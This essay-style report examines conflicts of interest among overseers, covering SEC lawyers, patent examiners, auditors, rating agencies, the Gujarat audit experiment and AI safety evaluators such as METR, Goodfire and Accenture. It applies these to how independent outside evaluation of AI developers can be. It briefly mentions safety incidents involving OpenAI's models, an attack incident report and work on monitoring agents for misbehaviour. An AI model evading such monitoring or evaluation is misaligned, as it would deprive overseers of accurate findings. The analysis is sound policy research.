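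Elisabeth Kempf found more encouraging evidence in *The Job Rating Game* (2020), a study of analysts at the rating agency Moody's. The analysts rated securitised debt, which investment banks create by bundling loans. The banks want high ratings for these products and often hire the analysts. Analysts who later joined an investment bank were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar products at the same time, except on products from their future employer. Most of the products they rated came from other banks, so their greater accuracy affected more products than their favouritism did.

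The evidence on bank supervisors is less direct. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi collected supervisors' CVs for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) and compared job moves with enforcement across US states. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas if they were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when it was light. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggest that supervisors gain from strict and complicated rules because banks will pay for people who understand them. This third prediction about ambition is only partly reassuring, since a complicated rule isn't necessarily a good one. The study also didn't match individual supervisors to their decisions about future employers, so it could easily have missed the kind of favouritism found in the patent data.

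### Why the studies disagree

The SEC study mostly measured how tough a lawyer was across all her cases, while the patent study could isolate how an examiner treated one firm. Kempf measured both and found that the same analysts did better work in general but worse work when a future employer was involved.

Which effect is larger depends on how much of an overseer's work concerns firms she might join. Suppose an overseer with no outside ambitions catches 70% of faults. An ambitious one works harder and catches 80% at most firms, but only 40% at firms that might hire her. If those firms make up 5% of her cases, she catches 78% overall, and the public benefits from her ambition. If they make up half of her cases, she catches only 60%. With these numbers, ambition does net harm once possible employers make up more than a quarter of her cases.

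The jobs also differ in how easily employers can see good work and how much one person can decide alone.

| Overseer | Does the future employer gain from leniency? | Can employers see whether the work was good? | Who else has a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyer | Sometimes, if it is defending the case | Yes, from court records and damages | Supervisors and the SEC's commissioners |
| Patent examiner | Yes, on every application it files | Partly, since few patents ever face a court test | A supervisor who mostly waves decisions through |
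| Credit analyst | Yes, on ratings of its own debt or products | Yes, once borrowers default or don't | A rating committee |

An overseer gains little from being accurate if nobody can tell. A wrongly granted patent may go unchallenged until it expires, so the examiner's reputation doesn't suffer, but a top-rated bond that defaults embarrasses the analyst who rated it. Discretion also matters, because an official who must persuade a committee can do few favours. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise presents the revolving door as more harmful in some agencies than in others, which is a better starting point than a general rule for or against it.

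### How a cooling-off period works

A cooling-off rule has to specify whom it covers, when the period starts, what those people may not do during it, and who is penalized if someone breaks it. A well-known example for auditors is Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller, chief accounting officer or equivalent used to work for the firm and took part in the company's audit in the year before the new audit begins.

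For example, an accountant last works on a company's audit in March 2026, and the company makes her its finance chief in June. Her old firm can't begin the next audit in September, because she took part in one only six months earlier. The company may keep her, but it has to find another auditor. If she had joined in June 2027, her old firm could have started that September's audit. The restriction applies to the accounting firm, which loses a client and so has a strong reason to discourage early moves.

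The SEC's own senior staff may not personally appear before the agency on behalf of clients for one year after leaving. Robert Khuzami, who had run the SEC's enforcement division, faced this limit when he joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

Both rules mainly address what people do after they move. They stop a former overseer from using recent contacts, or from dealing with old colleagues while they still defer to her. They do much less to reduce the temptation to be lenient beforehand. Suppose a private job pays $300,000 a year more than an official's current one and she expects to hold it for five years, for a total gain of $1.5 million. Even a stricter rule that barred her from the job for a year would leave $1.2 million of that gain, or four-fifths, if she earned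 her old salary during that year.

### What cooling-off periods achieve and cost

The best-known study behind the concern about auditors who join clients is Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams's *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004). It compared companies that had a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director with companies that didn't. Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals, meaning that more of their reported profit came from accounting adjustments that their ordinary business didn't explain. They were also more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating reported profit.

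Menon and Williams's results fit the idea that former partners know how to get adjustments past their old firm. But companies that prefer aggressive accounting may also prefer to hire former auditors, in which case the hire reflects that preference rather than causing the accounting. In a 2005 study of financial executives whom companies had hired straight from their auditors, Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found little evidence of extra earnings management. Neither study tested whether auditors had gone easy on a client before it hired them, so neither provides much evidence about career incentives themselves.

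Some US states restrict where the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities may work after leaving office. In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that commissioners in these states were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards, so the laws seem to have worked in that narrow sense. These commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States with such laws may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if the restrictions deterred people with good job prospects elsewhere.

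Researchers who found opposite effects of the revolving door share this worry about recruits. deHaan and colleagues wrote that if the SEC closed the revolving door, it would probably have to raise pay or accept weaker lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism among patent examiners but declined to recommend a cooling-off period for them. They thought it might discourage talented people from joining the office, and that the prospect of a private job might make examiners work much harder. They couldn't tell from their data whether those benefits outweighed the favouritism.

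### Moves from evaluators to AI companies

Several people moved from government testing bodies to AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). She oversaw agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in February 2025 and now runs Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). Nobody has shown that Kelly gave Anthropic easier terms than OpenAI, though a biased director might have done so.

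In September 2026, Paul Christiano, whose research center gave rise to METR, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He had worked on tests of advanced models at CAISI, and he kept a post there as a senior technical adviser. The foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the second recusal, a director of OpenAI would be judging its competitors. The recusal does not cover the period before his appointment, when he may already have known that a seat was possible. The foundation did not say when the talks began.

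Christiano's case shows that a list of ties can predict little. Besides having worked at OpenAI, he had belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic until he joined the government in 2024, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). A critic could argue that he was biased in either direction. The Korean newspaper also reported criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation, and named other recruits, including the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in July. Ball had helped to write AI policy, which raises different questions from testing a company's models.

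Tomek Korbak went from the UK AISI to OpenAI, where he worked on monitoring AI agents for misbehaviour, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. He was one of the three employees OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026. Before the firing, he had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Afterwards, the three urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Whatever the reason for the firing, Korbak does not seem to have got his job by being lenient towards OpenAI. His conduct there is only weak evidence about his earlier work at the UK AISI, but his move to OpenAI is even weaker evidence.

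### The incentives of AI evaluators

AI evaluators are in a worse position than SEC lawyers in one respect, because almost every company they examine is also a possible employer. A lawyer who angers one law firm can apply to hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they are the obvious places for an evaluator to earn more. In the earlier example, ambition did more harm than good once possible employers made up more than a quarter of an official's cases. For someone who tests only leading developers' models, the share is close to 100%.

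Demand for such people is also intense. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Google had lost two prominent researchers in a month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and that Meta had spent heavily to lure others. Most evaluators are far less famous, but the UK AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, many with experience that developers also want. A government body can't match what a company with billions in revenue can pay.

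Tabakovic and Wollmann noted that the examiner's name appears prominently on the patent office's letters, so a law firm knows who ruled on its application. AI developers often know who evaluated them, too. Under the agreements that OpenAI announced with four outside assessors in November 2026, it can in many cases approve each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A researcher who hopes for a job or another assignment at OpenAI knows that the company will remember who wrote the report.

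Employers can recognise good work more easily in some tasks than in others. An evaluator who breaks into a company's monitoring system has shown a skill the company would happily pay for, and the company can check that the vulnerability is real. Ambition probably makes evaluators better at this kind of testing. It is harder to check a judgement that a model's overall risk is low, or that a safety argument is good enough. Such a judgement may not be tested for years, if ever, and a reviewer can soften the wording without getting any fact wrong, so leniency is more likely and harder to detect.

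Nobody has tested this on AI evaluators, and there are too few reports to test it well yet. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions, whereas METR's list of evaluation reports had fifteen entries. Researchers could start by recording who worked on each report and where they went next. If evaluators keep their individual drafts, researchers might within a few years be able to compare how co-authors of the same review judged a company that later hired one of them.

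### OpenAI's reported approach to Goodfire

A developer can also buy an entire evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a for-profit company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in 2026. The talks took place in the summer, while OpenAI was investigating safety incidents involving its own models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the talks, which ended without a deal. On November 16 OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside the company.

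The reported price was at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February. The gain would be far larger than any salary offer, and it would go to Goodfire's owners, including any employees who hold shares. If the owners thought OpenAI might make another offer, they would have a reason to keep it happy. They would also have a reason to impress it with good work, because OpenAI was apparently interested in Goodfire for methods that might explain how the models behaved. Both of the original predictions therefore apply to companies as well as to individuals.

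Goodfire's managers reportedly decided against selling the company because they expected it to be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. That is evidence against the idea that they wanted OpenAI to take over the company, but it also means that they see AI developers as customers. Anthropic is also an investor, having joined the $50 million funding round reported in Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). The Information reported that Anthropic's share was $1 million. Goodfire therefore has financial reasons to please OpenAI, and one of its part-owners competes with OpenAI.

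How much this matters depends on who relies on Goodfire's findings. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to fix problems during training, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). thezvi wrote that this looks a lot like contract work. A contractor hired to find faults has little reason to hide them from the client, so the prospect of a sale should do limited damage to the internal work. It would be a much bigger problem if the public or a regulator relied on Goodfire to say whether OpenAI's models were safe.

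### Rules that would fit AI evaluators

An ordinary cooling-off period would suit AI evaluators poorly. A one-year ban on joining any leading developer would close off most of the private market for their skills, while the SEC's rule only stops former officials from appearing before one agency. Technical knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI than in securities law, so a year away would do more harm to an evaluator's career. METR and the UK AISI already struggle to compete for staff, and Law and Long's results suggest that a broad ban would make hiring harder. The ban also wouldn't apply if a developer took over an evaluation organisation, unless it covered organisations as well as individuals.

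A narrower rule would apply only to jobs at companies whose models the person had recently examined. That would leave some jobs open, but for an evaluator who has worked with every major developer, it would be nearly as restrictive as a general ban.

Recusal is less burdensome. US ethics law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Private evaluators could adopt the same rule and require staff to tell their employer as soon as they apply to a developer or reply to its recruiter. Boards could apply the rule when a developer proposes to buy the organisation. Recusal removes the conflict when it is most acute, but it relies on honest disclosure and doesn't cover someone who only hopes to apply next year.

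Rating agencies have a further safeguard that could catch some of those cases. Since 2010, US law has required an agency to review an analyst's recent work when the analyst leaves for a company whose debt he helped to rate, and to revise the rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. An AI evaluator could similarly have a colleague recheck a departing researcher's last year of reports on the new employer. The researcher would know in advance about the check, whether or not he had told anyone about his plans. The colleague would need the old test records and sometimes the model version that the researcher tested.

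## When the overseen company chooses and pays

An evaluator who would never take a job at an AI company may still want to keep that company as a client. A company that appoints its own auditor can decline to reappoint it after a harsh report, and the auditor knows this without being threatened. Everyone at the auditing firm shares the interest in keeping the client, including any colleague who might recheck the work.

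### What a client is worth to its auditor

Suppose an auditor has found a fault and is deciding whether to report it. An adverse report makes the client more likely to hire someone else. Call that added chance *d*, and call the yearly profit from the client *m*. Money next year is worth less to the auditor than money today, so let a dollar next year be worth δ dollars now, where δ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. A dollar in two years is worth δ², and so on, which makes the client's future business worth:

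m × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δm/(1 − δ)

Hiding the fault is also risky. Call the chance that someone catches the auditor *p*, and the resulting loss from lawsuits, fines and departing clients *L*. An auditor who cares only about money gains by hiding the fault if:

d × δm/(1 − δ) > p × L

To take some invented figures, let the client bring in $1 million a year and let δ be 0.8. The client's future business is then worth $4 million. If an adverse report adds a 50% chance of losing the client, reporting costs the auditor $2 million on average. If the auditor has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then lose $10 million, hiding costs only $1 million, so hiding pays. Small changes to the arrangement can reverse this result or make it much worse:

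| Change to the example | Gain from hiding | Expected cost of hiding | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $1 million | Hide |
| The client can't drop the auditor over a report (d = 0) | $0 | $1 million | Report |
| The chance of getting caught rises to 30% (p = 0.3) | $2 million | $3 million | Report |
| The auditor also earns $3 million a year from other work for the client | $8 million | $1 million | Hide |

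In the last row, an angry client would cancel the other work too. The auditor's chance of getting caught would then have to exceed 80% for honesty to be more profitable, which no inspection system is likely to achieve. Removing the client's power to drop the auditor works however large the fees are.

The model leaves out conscience, which most auditors presumably have. But it also assumes the fault is clear-cut, which makes hiding it look more blatant than it usually is. In a doubtful case, an auditor can give the client the benefit of the doubt without lying, and nobody can easily prove later that he should have known better.

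### Choosing the mildest auditor

A company can also get a mild report without pressuring anyone. Suppose three honest auditors each have a 70% chance of finding a certain fault, and one auditor's success doesn't affect another's. A company that hires one at random gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it instead lets all three take a preliminary look and then appoints one who found nothing, it gets a clean report whenever at least one misses the fault, which happens about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The public then sees a clean report more than twice as often, even though no auditor has hidden anything.

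Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument about bonds in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). They showed that shopping does more damage when the rated product is complicated, because honest raters disagree more and the company has a wider range of opinions to choose from. AI evaluators have not settled on common methods, so their honest opinions probably vary widely. Companies have few evaluators to choose from for now, but that will change if firms like Accenture enter the field.

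Researchers can't detect opinion-shopping just by checking whether reports improve after a company changes auditors, because a company in trouble is more likely both to change auditors and to get a bad report from the new one. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox instead estimated what report each company in a British sample would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. He concluded that the companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, so their decisions seem to have helped them avoid such reports. The weakness of this method is that it compares real reports with estimated ones.

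### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating offers an unusually clean comparison because one large agency changed who paid it while its main competitor did not. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) earned its money from investors who subscribed to its ratings. It then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as Moody's had done since 1970.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While investors paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After issuers began paying S&P, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

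The increase in S&P's ratings was also limited to bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit quality. With higher fees, the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, and with weaker credit, the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before 1974, but it's hard to see why a correction for harshness would have depended on fees.

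### Experts who think they work for one side

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts favour whoever hires them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files and assess how dangerous the offenders were. They told each expert, at random, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

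Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average expert on the prosecution's side gave a higher score than about 80% of the experts on the defence's side. The gap was generally wider on a test that requires judgements of character, such as whether the offender lacks remorse, than on one based mostly on facts such as previous convictions.

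This experiment is the strongest evidence that a hiring relationship itself changes what experts conclude. Random assignment ruled out choosing experts who already leaned one way. Lawyers in real trials can choose such experts, so the bias there may well be larger. The experts had little reason to think that a particular score would earn them more money, and many probably believed they were being objective. If so, the client-loss model is too optimistic, because even an auditor whom the client can't dismiss may start to see the evidence as the client sees it.

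A lawyer in a trial openly wants to win, whereas a company that hires a safety evaluator may sincerely want to know about its faults. Evaluators are probably less inclined to side with such a client, at least until the findings threaten a product launch.

### Factory audits

Western brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 of these audits, using data on both the auditors and who paid. Few studies of whether people or rules matter more cover both.

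Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when the team was less experienced or less trained, when all its members were men, and when one of them had audited the factory before. Who does the audit and who pays for it therefore both seem to matter, so a brand that started paying for audits but kept sending the same poorly trained auditor would fix only part of the problem.

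The payers weren't randomly assigned, though. A factory that volunteers to pay may have fixed problems before the visit, in which case a short list of violations would be accurate. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories, but they couldn't observe everything a factory manager knows. Their result on payment deserves more weight because it agrees with the bond study and the experiment with court experts, which have different weaknesses.

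### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors and rating agencies usually reply that their opinions are valuable only because outsiders believe them, and that any one client is worth much less to a firm than its reputation. In terms of the model, they are claiming that *L* is so large that hiding a fault is never profitable.

Some good studies support them. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, covers more than 1,000 American companies in financial distress. The auditor of such a company has to decide whether to warn that it might not survive, and clients hate that warning. Auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were no less likely to issue it. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison reached a similar conclusion about rating agencies in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies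 with Market Anticipation* (2003). If agencies protected clients, they would have been slow to downgrade the issuers that mattered most to them, and those issuers' bond prices would have fallen well before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison studied about 2,000 rating changes and found no sign that such conflicts had much influence.

The mortgage crisis came a few years later. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, more than 90% of the top ratings that agencies gave to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. This was partly due to bad forecasts of house prices, but a handful of banks also brought most of the business and could take it elsewhere, so *d* and *m* were both much higher than for an ordinary company's bond. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its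 ratings, and it is still one of the world's two largest rating agencies.

Reputation can also fail because the firm and the employee have different things to lose. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Protecting Enron was a bad risk for the firm, which collapsed in 2002. But Enron was by far the most important client of the Houston partner who ran the audit. When Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it.

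Studies of new competitors in credit rating help explain when reputation keeps ratings accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well as Fitch, an agency that issuers pay, gained market share. Han Xia found in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to cover that company.

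Clients can switch to a competitor that also depends on them, but a competitor that doesn't need their business can embarrass a lenient agency, which raises *p*. Reputation therefore seems to discipline an auditor mainly when someone outside the arrangement can show that the auditor was wrong. In AI, outsiders can do this for models that anyone can download or use, but hardly at all for a company's unreleased models or internal practices, which are what embedded evaluators will examine.

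### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring in such evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to expose flaws, test its safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

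Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries and will bring that experience to its evaluations. This experience suggests that Accenture is competent, but not that it is independent. Accenture gained part of it by selling Anthropic's products, which is the source of the conflict of interest.

Anthropic and Accenture do a lot of other business together. Nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture also markets a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is the situation in the last row of the table.

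American securities rules would probably not allow a financial auditor to work under these conditions. They bar an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it has a direct business relationship, unless the firm is only an ordinary customer of the company or provides it with professional services. A joint business group looks like exactly the kind of relationship these rules are meant to prevent, but they don't cover AI evaluators.

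Accenture's size is some protection, but less than it seems. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal amounts over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was also tiny. The share of Faculty's work that comes from Anthropic matters more, as does whether the people who write the reports answer to anyone responsible for selling Claude. The two companies could easily reduce the second problem by not letting the joint business group decide the evaluators' pay and promotion.

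Punishing Accenture would also hurt Anthropic, which relies on consultants to bring Claude into large companies. That lowers *d*, but the protection may not last. In October Anthropic was reported to be setting up a European consultancy with the investment firm Hg to do work that Accenture had mostly done for it until then. Accenture's shares fell by more than 4% that day, according to etailment's *Anthropic-Beratung* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. Investors evidently think Anthropic's decisions matter a good deal to Accenture. If Anthropic builds its own consultancies, it will need Accenture less, but Accenture will still need access to Claude for its customers.

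Accenture also has commercial interests in other developers. It announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The evaluation deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do the same work for other developers. A harsh report on Anthropic could lose Accenture those clients as well as Anthropic if they want a lenient evaluator, but it would help Accenture win them if they want one that the public believes. Nobody yet knows which preference is more common among developers.

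Anthropic accepts that the funding is not ideal. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources," The Straits Times reported. Anthropic had already proposed this in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until such a system exists, it plans to work with different evaluators under different funding arrangements, including METR and others that would fund their own work (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*).

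A common fund would solve only half of the problem. If every developer paid into a pool, and the pool paid whichever evaluator a developer selected, the money would no longer come from the company under examination. But the evaluator would still lose that money if the company selected someone else the next year, so *d* in the model would stay the same. The pool would help much more if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, for example by lot.

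Anthropic's mix of paid and unpaid evaluators could at least provide evidence about whether payment affects findings. If Faculty and METR separately answered the same question about the same model, readers could see whether the paid evaluator was milder. The comparison would be fair only if both had the same access, which they don't at present. METR has access similar to an employee's, while Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage with more limited access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

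### What the open letter would rule out

The researchers' letter on "meaningfully independent" evaluators came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement and had more than 200 signatories by October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The arrangement meets the letter's first condition because Anthropic doesn't own or govern Accenture. But it appears to fail the second, which concerns other significant business with the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggested.

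The third condition, on payment, is weak. It forbids rewards that depend on the findings, such as a bonus for a clean report, but it allows a flat fee from the company under examination. The auditor in the worked example earned a flat fee, and hiding the fault was still more profitable because the client could decide not to renew. S&P's fees after 1974 were not bonuses for high ratings either. If the client can stop paying at will, the fee depends to some extent on the findings, even when the contract sets a flat amount.

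The letter may stop there for practical reasons. A ban on all payment from developers would leave only the few evaluators funded by donors or governments. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, which could lower *d* if it covered the loss of future contracts. That protection would be hard to enforce, though, because a company can nearly always find another reason not to renew a contract.

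Evaluators drew up these conditions, and some of them compete with Accenture for influence and access. A rule against other business with developers would exclude most large consulting firms and benefit specialist nonprofits. The rule may still be a good one, since financial regulators adopted similar rules without a competitive motive, but the evaluators' interest in the outcome is a reason to judge the conditions on the evidence rather than on the signatories' reputations.

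### Access and computing credits as payment

METR was not paid to assess Claude Opus 5.5, but its free use of AI companies' models can act like a fee. If a company gives an evaluator $1 million worth of free computing a year and can withdraw it at any time, the evaluator has as much to lose as an auditor who earns $1 million a year from a client.

Donors could replace the free computing by paying METR's bills, but only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models. An evaluator who loses that access may also lose the donors and staff who came to support or do the work it allows. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost."

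A company can also offer more access as a reward. Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR at the top and SecureBio at the bottom. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio's staff therefore know that Anthropic will read their review before deciding whether to move SecureBio up a tier, though Anthropic may well intend to judge only whether SecureBio is competent and keeps secrets.

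Evaluators who care only about safety can also be tempted to stay quiet. Suppose an evaluator wants the public to learn about as many faults as possible. It expects to find one fault a year, discounts the future at the same rate as before (δ = 0.8), and thinks that publishing today's fault carries a 50% risk of losing access. The faults it could reveal in later years are together worth four faults today, so publishing now reveals one fault at an expected loss of two (0.5 × 4). Staying quiet therefore looks like the responsible choice.

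An evaluator that withholds findings to protect its access will have the same reason to withhold them every year. If it follows that reasoning consistently, it never publishes anything, and its access does the public no good. Staying silent makes sense only for minor faults, and only if the evaluator would speak up about a major one. Outsiders cannot check whether it would, and the evaluator may not know either.

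Such considerations have affected at least one published report. METR and Redwood Research stood by their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. So an evaluator can take no money and still choose its words with future invitations in mind. They were protecting access for the whole field as well as for themselves, so sending a different nonprofit probably wouldn't have helped.

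Access to Anthropic has not stopped METR from publishing alarming results. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researchers working inside the company estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was speeding up the research. But thezvi also noted that this finding was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying themselves. A finding that Anthropic had broken a promise or concealed an accident would be a better test of METR's independence.

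Even a government body can lose access to a developer's models. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to a headline alongside ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The company may have had reasons unrelated to anything the institute had written, but other evaluators will still have noticed that a developer can turn away a state institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power," and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change that.

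## When someone else assigns the auditor

If an evaluator is lenient because the company can drop it, the obvious remedy is to have someone else choose the evaluator. No AI developer seems to have been subject to such a rule yet, but economists have studied its effects on factories in India and town governments in Italy.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An outside firm visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could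 lose its certificate.

Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. They put 233 of these plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

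- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

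The auditors in both groups were outside firms with the same certificates, so their formal independence was the same. The groups differed only in the rules on who appointed, paid and checked the auditors. This makes the experiment the most direct test available of whether such rules matter beyond formal independence.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to back-check some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, auditors whom the plants had hired reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who doesn't measure will naturally pick a number that is legal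 but unremarkable, even for a clean plant.

| Measure | Plant chose the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | about 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the limit.

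Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Capping the most extreme readings lowers that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though there are good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts and many of them stayed over the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when a plant was only slightly over.

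### Which parts of the new system mattered

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a pool pays the fees but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If auditors are assigned to plants at random but nobody checks their work, they can take bribes or skip the measurements.

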